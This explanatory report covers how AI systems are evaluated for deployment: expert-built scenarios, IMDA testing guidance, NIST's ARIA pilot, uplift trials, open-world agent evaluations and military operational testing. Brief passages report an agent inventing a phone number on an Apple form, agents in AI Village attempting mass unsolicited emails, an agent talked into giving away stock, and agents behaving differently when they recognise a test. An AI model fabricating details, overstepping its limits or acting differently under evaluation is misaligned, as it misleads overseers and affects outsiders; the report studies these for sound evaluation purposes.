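The researchers tried the worksheet with experts in healthcare, online content moderation and intelligence analysis, then with 17 experts in US financial services, including people from some of the country's five largest financial institutions. In meetings of about an hour, two researchers asked two to four experts from one organisation about their "top" uses of AI and let them decide what "top" meant. Most picked uses that promised large gains, often in productivity.

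The meetings produced six use cases: cyber defence, help for software developers, gathering evidence on financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, drafting credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. All six were internal, so customers would not deal with the AI directly. The experts may have chosen them for that reason, since they stressed that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers.

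The researchers then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand the use cases into scenarios in three steps:

1. The model wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions. The researchers checked that each one was distinct and realistic.
2. For the approved titles, the model wrote the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics. The researchers checked these for accuracy and completeness.
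3. The model wrote a short story of someone using the system, and an objective for the people testing it. The researchers checked that both were ready for use.

The team also adjusted its prompts after each step until the output was consistent. Checking at each stage stops a bad idea from growing into a full scenario. If the model had written everything at once, it would have given even an unrealistic title plausible users, risks and metrics. Two members checked every scenario, and the team later sought more financial experts for a final review.

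The result was 107 scenarios. Those for call-centre support include resolving disputed transactions, deciding when to pass a customer to a specialist, and controlling which customer data staff can see. Each needs different test data, and mistakes in each cause different harm, so a single score for "call-centre support" would hide how well a system handles each one.

The scenarios do not include how often each situation occurs, which is needed for the expected-loss formula. The researchers wrote roughly equal numbers of scenarios for each use case, and an evaluator who averaged the results would be assuming that every scenario is equally common and equally important. She would have to add the bank's own frequencies and costs. People checking the scenarios are also better at removing unrealistic ones than at noticing missing ones. Choong and colleagues have guiding questions for judging whether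 a scenario is complete, but they have not yet formally tested the questions with experts.

Some outcomes are hard to measure no matter how good the scenario is. For example, a bank that uses AI to write reports of suspicious activity rarely learns whether a report helped the police. The procedure also doesn't include testing AI systems on the scenarios, so there is no evidence yet that results on them predict performance at a bank better than ordinary benchmark results do.

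### Testing the system in its setting

Once the evaluator has her scenarios, she must run them on the assembled system. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. They should also isolate the test from live services, so that a test refund doesn't transfer real money. The test cases should match the system's purpose, cover its topics and the ways it can fail, and include the different ways people phrase their requests. For example, a system that writes medical documents should be tested on summarizing real consultations instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

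The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. She can check the order of an agent's actions if it must follow a fixed procedure, but that check would penalise good work if the agent is free to choose its own route. In that case, she should check the final state of the records instead. Singapore AISI also recommends checking that the agent did what it claims to have done.

Its advice draws on IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and communications regulator. IMDA also recommends testing the parts of a system separately, because a correct answer can hide a fault. An assistant might state the right refund period even though its search tool retrieved an irrelevant document, and then fail when the policy changes.

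IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because the same invented detail might be harmless in a poem and dangerous in medical advice. Each organisation should set its own threshold before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to adjust the threshold to fit them. It can base the threshold on how well people or the previous version of the system do the job. It can lower the threshold afterwards if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the process.

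IMDA recommends "hard gates" for the worst failures, so that a good average cannot offset them. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 per cent of the answers to be safe. But a single piece of harmful specialist advice requires investigation whatever the overall score. The refund shop might set a hard gate for payments to the wrong person. Hard gates correct a weakness of expected loss, which treats a hundred $5 mistakes the same as one $500 mistake.

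A hard gate is only as reliable as its test. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If the assistant passes all 50 tests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the 10,000 or so that IMDA states. A test with 10,000 prompts would catch at least one such failure only 63 per cent of the time. To guard against very rare failures, a shop is better off adding a rule to its payment software than running a larger test.

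Organisations that test real applications already largely tie their tests to the use case. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications that people outside the organisation would use. They chose measures to suit each application. For Changi Airport's chatbot, they counted refusals of questions it should have answered, and for a hiring tool, they compared outcomes by sex and race. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what practitioners think is worth testing, but not of whether their tests predicted later performance.

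As with operational tests, results from this kind of testing are hard to compare across deployments. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem.

### The case for general tests

Use cases would matter much less if one model were best at everything, and benchmark data partly support that idea. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from one leaderboard, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. For the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, the average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation in scores on a held-out work benchmark.

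*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern among 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

This is good evidence that a model with much higher general scores will usually be better for a given use. A buyer comparing this year's model with one from two years ago probably doesn't need a special test to rank them. But Zhu found that the main factor behind the scores closely tracked release date, and buyers often choose between models released at about the same time. The predictions are too rough to rank models with similar scores. Predictions from Zhu's general average were typically off by nearly half a standard deviation on a work benchmark. A median error of 3.93 points means that half the predictions are off by more than that, and A led B by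 only 4.3 points in the refund example.

Models can also have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicts scores well from a single number for each model, but acknowledges that a model that is better at programming may be worse at understanding images. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult general-knowledge benchmark, although some of its correlations are based on very few models.

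Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of weights affects rankings. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that models increasingly trade performance on one task against another, or against safety and cost, so different weightings give different rankings. But *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, changed the weights of its marking criteria and found that no model moved by more than one place. This suggests that a ranking may be quite stable within one profession. The test did not compare banking with other kinds of work, however, and a change of one place can still decide which model comes first.

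None of these studies compares benchmark scores with results in actual use. Even when the correlation is high, the best model may not be good enough. The models at the top of that ranking still failed about three-quarters of the bank tasks.

Another objection is that a general model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Choong and colleagues agree that a complete list would be exceedingly difficult to compile and keep up to date. This is a strong reason for developers to rely on general benchmarks, but a weak one for buyers, who usually have only a few uses in mind. Buyers can also share some of the testing. Call centres and software teams exist in most industries, so companies could start from the same scenarios and put in their own frequencies and costs. IMDA accepts public benchmarks where they are well designed and represent the organisation's own context. Where mistakes do little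 harm and are easy to spot, as in a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, a general score and a short trial may be all a buyer needs.

Dangerous abilities raise an objection to use-case testing that is harder to answer. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, people can misuse that ability whether the developer intended the model for programming, tutoring or customer service. A test limited to the intended use would miss it. Government institutes therefore test some models for such abilities directly. For example, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* lists a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

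For this purpose, weighting inputs by the mix of ordinary requests is wrong, because an attacker will choose whichever inputs do the most damage. Evaluators need to know the most that the model can do with skilled prompting and good tools, not how it does on average. They still have to describe the attacker's use. Choong and colleagues propose guiding questions about the abilities, motives and constraints that a scenario assumes an attacker has. Without these assumptions, an evaluator cannot tell whether a model that breaks into an undefended practice network would help an attacker against a bank.

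## Tests with people and realistic tasks before deployment

Before customers use a system, its owner can recruit people to try it, or give it a long task in a realistic setting. NIST's ARIA programme tests the same chatbot with fixed prompts, attacks and ordinary conversations. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who do not. In open-world evaluations, researchers give an AI agent one long task, often on live websites, and then read through what it did.

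### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme with seven chatbot applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil et al., November 2025). NIST tests only applications that their owners submit, and it lets participants stay anonymous (NIST, 2024).

The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stands in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it has to respect the user's diet, which stands in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it plans a trip, and the risk is that it confidently states something false. However, an application that avoids revealing a show's plot may still reveal a customer's address.

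NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In model testing, they answered a fixed script. The eight Meal Planner prompts all ask about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and "the more raw, the better".
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
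- In field testing, people supposed that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, chatted for as long as they liked and filled in a questionnaire.

Field testing in NIST's ARIA programme was a scenario test despite its name, because participants did not have to eat the meal or take the trip. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for operational testing or certification. The programme's main strength is that the application and the scenario stay the same while the source of the messages changes.

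### How the CoRIx score works

Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues and answered questions such as whether a risk was present, whether the application had broken a rule and whether its answers were useful. Withholding permitted information counted as breaking a rule, so an application could not get a perfect score by refusing everything. The rest of the data came from the testers' questionnaires.

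NIST combined the answers in a "measurement tree" called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Individual questions are at the bottom of the tree, and each level above summarises the one below. Scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. *Branching Out* (2025) formally defines measurement trees and uses CoRIx as its example.

NIST (2025) published full example scores for three of the applications. Apart from rounding, all of them fit this rule:

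score for one kind of test = (mean of annotators' items + median of questionnaire items)/2

overall score = highest of the three test scores

The scripted prompts involved no human testers, so their score is just the annotators' mean. The travel application's five items averaged 0.72 (0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62). With ordinary testers, the annotators' items averaged 3.06 and the median questionnaire item was 1.67, giving a score of 2.36. The application's red-teaming score of 2.88 was the highest of the three, so it became the overall score.

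| | Travel application | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary testers | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons across columns are not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore doesn't show that it is riskier than the travel application. Comparisons within a column are more informative. The meal planner did much worse on the script than with ordinary testers, and also worse than with people who were trying to break it, while the travel application did best on the script.

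Some of this difference could come from the questions, since the tests with people included questionnaires and extra annotation items. But on the five annotation items that all three kinds of test share, the meal planner still scores 6.30 on the script and 2.84 with ordinary testers, and the travel application scores 0.72 and 2.13. The prompts are a more likely explanation. The meal script is one barbecue with several traps in it, while the testers chose their own meals. The travel script is five questions about a day out in Baltimore, while the testers could ask about anywhere. An evaluator who had run only the scripts would have judged the meal planner too harshly and the travel application too favorably.

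NIST takes the highest risk score, which prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, much as IMDA's hard gates do. But the result then depends heavily on how the questionnaire items behind that score are combined. When ordinary testers rated the TV application, the items on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each scored 5.00, another item scored 1.67, and the item on revealing spoilers, the failure the scenario was about, scored 0. If NIST had used the mean of these items (3.33) instead of the median (5.00), the application's overall score would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29. The application got its highest risk score because testers found it mediocre, and hardly because it gave plots away.

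NIST also decided only after the testing was over which questions would count towards the score, although it says that future evaluations can settle this at the design stage. The data on content quality are thin, as only 65 of the 1,582 annotations were about it, compared with 964 about risk. One content item scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications with ordinary testers, so it barely distinguished a good answer about travel from a poor one about food. Before calibration, the annotators could not tell whether a rule had been broken in 111 cases, compared with 185 where they recorded a broken rule and 445 where they recorded none.

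The scores have no margins of error. NIST is working on adding them, and on weights for the different questions. The pilot is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an assessment of any application. Other organisations can now plan similar tests with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST published in September 2026.

### Uplift studies

A chatbot can do well in a test like ARIA even if its users would have done just as well without it. An uplift study measures the difference the AI makes. Suppose the refund shop is considering an assistant that drafts decisions on disputed refunds for its clerks. If clerks choose whether to use it, and those who do settle more disputes correctly, the shop can't tell whether the AI helped or the better clerks were more likely to use it.

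Random assignment solves this problem. The shop draws lots to decide which clerks get the assistant. The others form the control group and settle the same disputes with their usual tools. With enough clerks, the two groups will be similar in skill and experience, so any large difference in their results probably comes from the assistant.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it for the help AI could give people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. The title of NIST's draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, refers to "SI-driven uplift" because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of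 "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains this requirement.

The tools a control group may use determine what the study measures. If the group can search the web, the study measures how much better AI is than a web search. A study of whether AI helps people make weapons needs that comparison, because a would-be attacker can already search the web.

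It is hard to keep AI away from the control group. Some clerks may use a chatbot on their phones, and others may get the assistant's suggestions from a colleague at the next desk. In the AI group, some may ignore the assistant. If AI helps everyone equally, the effect is:

measured uplift = (1 − u − v) × true uplift

Here u is the share of the control group that uses AI anyway, and v is the share of the AI group that does not. If three in ten clerks in the control group use AI and one in ten in the AI group don't, a true gain of 10 percentage points will look like 6. The shop can monitor which tools each clerk uses. It can also assign whole teams instead of individuals, so that neighbours are in the same group, though it will then need more clerks. It should keep the same version of the model throughout, or it will measure a mixture of two assistants.

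Like a benchmark's metric, the outcome measure may not track the quality of the work. Speed is easy to record, but a clerk can be fast by approving every refund. AI can also make a written decision longer and more fluent without making it more correct. The shop would do better to have someone check each decision against the policy without knowing which clerks had the assistant.

The number of clerks depends mainly on the size of the gain the shop wants to detect. For a result that is either right or wrong, a standard approximation is:

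clerks per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The success rates without and with AI are p₁ and p₂. If the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, z₂ is 0.84. At the usual threshold, a useless assistant would appear to make a difference in 5 per cent of studies, and z₁ is 1.96. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims about cause and effect, which raises z₁ to 2.81.

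| Disputes settled correctly | Clerks per group, 5% threshold | Clerks per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% without AI, 80% with | 79 | 134 |
| 60% without AI, 70% with | 354 | 600 |
| 60% without AI, 65% with | about 1,470 | about 2,490 |

These figures assume one dispute per clerk. Giving each clerk more disputes would reduce the number of clerks needed, but it can't fully substitute for more clerks, because clerks differ. If contamination makes a 10-point gain look like 6 points, as in the example, the shop would need about 975 clerks per group instead of 354.

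Few organisations can recruit that many people, least of all people with specialist skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after trial runs with volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. The researchers prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators and designers are not currently waiting for a yes-or-no answer.

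Detailed description is better than a tiny trial presented as precise. With 20 clerks in each group and a measured gain of 10 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 points worse to 39 points better. Such a trial could not show that the assistant was useless, or that it was safe. But close observation can't establish the size of an effect either, and some decisions depend on it. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once its model gives substantial help to novices, someone has to determine whether it does. Observation is most useful for finding out how the model helps people and for choosing what to measure in a larger trial.

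The results of even a large trial may not apply elsewhere. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists who had run uplift trials in fields such as biosecurity and education. They described difficulties including models that change quickly and participants with very different experience of AI. The control group also changes as people get used to having AI in their ordinary tools. A 2025 trial that compared AI with web search may have no equivalent today, because many web searches now come with an AI answer.

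### Open-world evaluations

Uplift studies need many people to do the same task, which limits how long the task can be. Open-world evaluations use much longer tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines them as tests in which an agent attempts one job, or a handful, that would take a person days or weeks. The agent usually works on live platforms, and people may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks it. Evaluators study the logs of the agent's actions instead of relying on a score.

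Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate what AI agents can do as well as overstate it. An agent that could do a job may score zero because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) stopped it. A researcher can easily help the agent past the CAPTCHA in a single trial, but can't do this by hand across hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks also have to limit spending on each task, so they may not show what an agent can do with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

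In their own first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy. They wanted to know whether the agent could cope with certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code and Apple's developer service. Before the test, they did two dry runs without submitting anything, which exposed faults in the set-up.

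The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of credentials it already had.

The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of the default 30, so the total reflects that choice more than the cost of making an app. Partway through, without prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

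A benchmark would have recorded only a success. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the credentials. The researchers had told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshots had visible formatting errors, so the approval was weak evidence of quality.

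The researchers also surveyed ten earlier tests, carried out between February 2025 and March 2026. The table gives five of them.

| Task | Cost | What the agents achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon Red* | Not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| Run a small office shop | Not disclosed | Weekly profit in the second phase | People talked the agent into giving away stock |
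| Write a C compiler | About $20,000 | Compiled Linux and passed 99% of a demanding test suite | Late bug fixes broke features that had worked |
| Write a web browser | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from production quality |
| Rebuild the web framework Next.js | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of its functions | Existing tools and tests did much of the work |

The office shop comes close to an operational test because it served real customers and used real money. Kapoor and colleagues include the compiler task, which ran in a closed environment, because of its length and the way people assessed it. Today's models would probably do better on most of these tasks, but newer models won't fix the compiler evaluation's failure to state clearly enough what a success was supposed to prove. Enthusiasts admired months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with a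 professional compiler and found it poor.

One success in one attempt cannot rule out a success rate as low as 5 per cent, because an agent with that rate would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20. Such an agent would be useless to a company that wants to publish its apps, but a spammer might be happy to pay for 20 attempts at $25 each, or $500 per published app. Apple would want to know about that early, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before they published it.

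They acknowledge other weaknesses. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and one agent's results may differ more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other, so these tests can't rank models. The web also changes, and next year's agent may find this year's solution online. Every intervention makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself, and even classifying the crash as a software failure required judgment. Assessing the work takes experts and a lot of time. A log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so reviewers may miss something important even with the help of software.

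To limit these problems, the researchers recommend that evaluators define the ability in advance, carry out dry runs, record each intervention and the reason for it, and publish costs and logs. Published logs let outsiders check the analysis, but they don't show whether the agent would succeed again. If the budget allows, several attempts would be more useful than any of these steps, because they would give at least a rough success rate.

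### When a test affects people outside it

The agent gave Apple a phone number reserved for fiction, so no stranger received a call. Other tests have come closer to bothering people. In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Evaluators can protect outsiders by cutting the agent off from the live internet, but this makes the test less realistic. An agent working on a copy of a website never has to wait ten days for a reviewer or deal with a form that has changed since last week. It may also recognise the copy as a test more easily, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. But evaluators can answer most questions about an agent without the live web. The refund shop can learn nearly everything it needs from a copy of its order system with payments switched off.

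Where a test does need live websites, evaluators can let the agent read freely but have a person approve anything it sends. In the App Store test, a person had to approve the app's release. The team also checked progress daily, but it found the invented phone number only when it reviewed the logs later. A person approving each form would have had a better chance of catching it, and this would have taken little time with one app and a few forms. Approving every message would take far longer for an agent that sends hundreds of emails. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using a second AI to monitor the first and flag odd behaviour as it happens, though it will miss some cases too.

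The risk of an incident also grows with the number of runs. If an agent oversteps its limits in one run out of 10,000, researchers who carry out a single evaluation will almost certainly see no incident. A company that carries out 50,000 runs should expect about five, and it needs a plan for them. Voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers such incidents during both training and evaluation. The agencies advise organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, keep the evidence and stop the agent's activity. They then advise organisations to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and check that containment works before letting the agent resume.

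## How operational testing works

The term "operational test" comes from the armed forces. The US military tests new equipment in two ways. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, developmental testing checks that a system meets its design requirements, and operational testing checks that it meets its operational intent. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as measuring how well a system accomplishes a mission when representative personnel use it in the planned environment.

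Suppose an army is buying a drone with software that marks military vehicles on the operator's screen. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the software finds the share of vehicles specified in the contract. In operational testing, an ordinary crew flies the drone over rough country, with decoys and radio jamming, and testers check whether the crew locates the vehicles in time. The drone could pass the developmental test and fail the operational one if the software mistook so many tractors for military vehicles that the crew stopped looking at the screen.

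*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's general rules for operational testing. Testers must use the production version of a system, or a representative one, with trained operators. The conditions must include extreme weather and the threats the system is likely to face, and the scenarios must come from the forces' plans for using it. A designated operational test agency runs the tests, rather than the programme's managers, who have reason to want a good result. The agency may reuse data from the developer's tests if the data pass a formal check, but it must still run its own tests to cover whatever is missing.

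The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most important programmes. Congress created the office in 1983, and it reports to lawmakers every year (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Why one test says less about AI

Testers of older equipment can often fill in the gaps between their tests. If a gun is accurate at one kilometre and at three, it will probably be accurate at two. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists five reasons why this kind of reasoning is less safe with AI. The examples here apply them to the drone:

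- Model outputs are unpredictable in practice, so good results on one flight do not guarantee good results on the next.
- Small changes in the input can change the output. A shadow across a tank might be enough to hide it from the software.
- Some models are too complex and opaque for engineers to work out which untested cases are safe.
- Models have a vast number of parameters, up to hundreds of millions for image recognition, and most have no clear meaning that would tell testers what to vary.
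- The output depends in complicated ways on the training data. Software that learned mainly from desert pictures may fail in snow.

Developers also change AI systems often, so a result may describe a version that nobody uses any more. The guidebook's remedies include involving testers while the model is still being trained, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. Proofs suit rules that engineers can state exactly, such as "never fly outside this area". Nobody can write an exact rule for what a tank looks like, so testers still need trials to check whether a system recognizes one.

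### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, adapts operational testing to AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the drone's software but not a chatbot.

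The work starts with the data, which the manual divides into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the trained model | Yes |
| Independent test | Assess operational performance | No |

The independent test set must share no items with the other sets. It must represent operations and include familiar, new and erroneous inputs. The programme and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, and the testers withhold the independent set. Sequestered benchmarks offer the same protection, but the questions in this set come from one intended use.

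The testers also help to write the contract, so that it gives them the access they need to the supplier's training data, models and training methods. A supplier that has not agreed to this in advance could refuse.

The test plan, which comes next, has to specify which measures the testers will use, how simulations will cover rare or dangerous conditions, and how the testers will judge the crew and the software as a team. It must also specify when and how often the model learns from new data, including whether it does so during the test, because the crew might end the week with a different model from the one they started with.

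Testers may examine the model alone, but must also examine it inside the complete system. For example, developers may compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may perform worse. Testers also check whether the crew can predict what the software will do, notice when it goes wrong, and react in time.

The manual suggests judging the adequacy of test data by how much they differ from the training data and by whether they contain the combinations of features that occur in operations. For example, a test set could include tanks, snow and darkness but no tank in snow at night.

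After a readiness review, the testers run the plan, automating what they can and recording every unexpected outcome. They then analyse the results and report them under the department's general procedures. Once the system is in service, testers must make it possible to detect drift (a change in the incoming data) promptly, and support switching the system off or returning to an earlier version. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger a new test.

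The manual leaves pass marks and sample sizes to each programme's plan. This is sensible for equipment as varied as drones and maintenance software, but it means the quality of a test depends heavily on who reviews the plan.

### Changes since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026.

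The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have an interest in saying so, but the rise in programmes per post supports their account of the workload.

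The manual does not seem to have changed. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still gave the manual's original date and recorded no amendment. Generative AI therefore remained outside the manual's scope, although the department's use of AI had changed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 reported uses across the department, and the examples GAO examined include agentic AI, which usually runs on generative models.

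A January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The Department of Defense has continued to publish guidance on developmental testing, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), but this guidance does not replace operational procedures for generative AI.

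### Operational tests in civilian service

A shop has no separate test agency, but it can introduce its refund assistant in stages, each exposing customers to a little more risk.

Operational testing can begin by running the assistant in parallel, often called shadow mode. The assistant reads each real request and records what it would do, while a clerk decides the case as before. Suppose the two disagree in 80 of 1,000 cases. That 8 per cent is not the assistant's error rate, because clerks make mistakes too. A senior colleague who reviews the 80 cases without knowing who made which decision might side with the assistant in 30. She should also check a sample of the cases where the assistant and the clerk agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Parallel running works less well for long conversations, because the customer is replying to the clerk and the shop never learns how she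 would have replied to the assistant.

In a limited release, the assistant deals with a small share of customers, or only with refunds under $20. The shop expands the release if the results meet criteria it set beforehand. It should choose the customers at random, because people who volunteer to try an AI assistant may be easier to serve. A small release limits the damage from a bad assistant but also gives the shop fewer cases to learn from. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and gives the assistant 1 per cent of them, it will have only about 300 cases after a month.

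The shop can also run a randomised comparison during normal business, assigning customers at random to the assistant or a clerk. This is an uplift study with real customers, and it can be much larger than one with recruits. Suppose 5 per cent of customers complain after dealing with a clerk, and the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent. By the formula for uplift studies, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, it needs about 8,100 customers in each group. Recruiting that many people to act out refund requests would be very expensive, but the shop would serve enough customers to fill both groups in 17 days.

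After the full release, the shop has to keep monitoring. Complaints alone are a poor guide, because few customers complain when they receive too much money. A weekly check of 200 random cases is better. If the checker finds ten mistakes, the error rate is about 5 per cent, with a margin of 3 points either way. This check would quickly reveal a jump to 15 per cent, but not a rise to 6 per cent. The shop should decide in advance what result would make it return to the previous version.

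Monitoring is easier when the evaluator can plant a case with a known answer. London's Metropolitan Police does this with live facial recognition. It puts an officer working nearby on a "blue list" and regularly checks that the system still recognises that officer, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

### A police trial of live facial recognition

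In live facial recognition, cameras film people in the street, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs. The software gives every comparison a score for similarity and alerts the police when a score reaches a set threshold. Evaluators want to know two rates:

hit rate = correct alerts for people on the watchlist / all passes by people on the watchlist

false-alert rate = passes by other people that cause an alert / all passes by other people

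The police cannot work out the hit rate from their own alerts, because if the software misses a wanted man, nobody knows he was there. ISO/IEC 19795-6 (2012), the part of the biometric standard on operational evaluation, covers performance measures for working systems, the data such systems can keep for monitoring, and rules for testing and reporting. Even with good records, calculating the hit rate requires knowing who walked past.

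In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, solved this problem by placing people of known identity in the crowd. The study used 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them film and television extras and some police cadets. In July and August 2022 they walked past the cameras at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff. Somebody scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each pass, and the scans recorded about 4,000 passes. About 132,000 other people walked towards the cameras.

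The volunteers were not on the live watchlist, because alerts about them would have interrupted the policing. The researchers saved the video and later ran it through the software, NEC's Neoface V4, with other watchlists. One contained about 178,000 police photographs of other people, so any alert for a volunteer had to be false. They then added the volunteers' photographs and counted how often the software recognised them. They ignored alerts for everyone else in the crowd, because nobody knew who those people were.

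The list was about 20 times as long as any that the police had used. A longer list contains more potential lookalikes and so produces more false alerts to study. To estimate the rate for an ordinary list, Mansfield scaled it down:

false-alert rate for 10,000 photographs ≈ false-alert rate for 178,000 photographs / 17.8

This works only while false alerts are rare. The table gives the results for one group of camera settings. The last two columns apply them to an imaginary day on which 30,000 people pass the cameras, ten of whom are on a watchlist of 10,000 photographs.

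| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alert rate, 178,000 photographs | False alerts on the imaginary day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | About 20 | 33% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | About 8 | 52% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | About 4 | 67% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | About 1 or fewer | At least 87% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | About 1 or fewer | At least 87% |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 would miss one or two more of the ten wanted people but would spare nearly 20 others from a false alert. The right threshold depends on who is on the watchlist. Police might accept many false alerts when looking for a missing child, but they should not when looking for people who have broken minor court orders.

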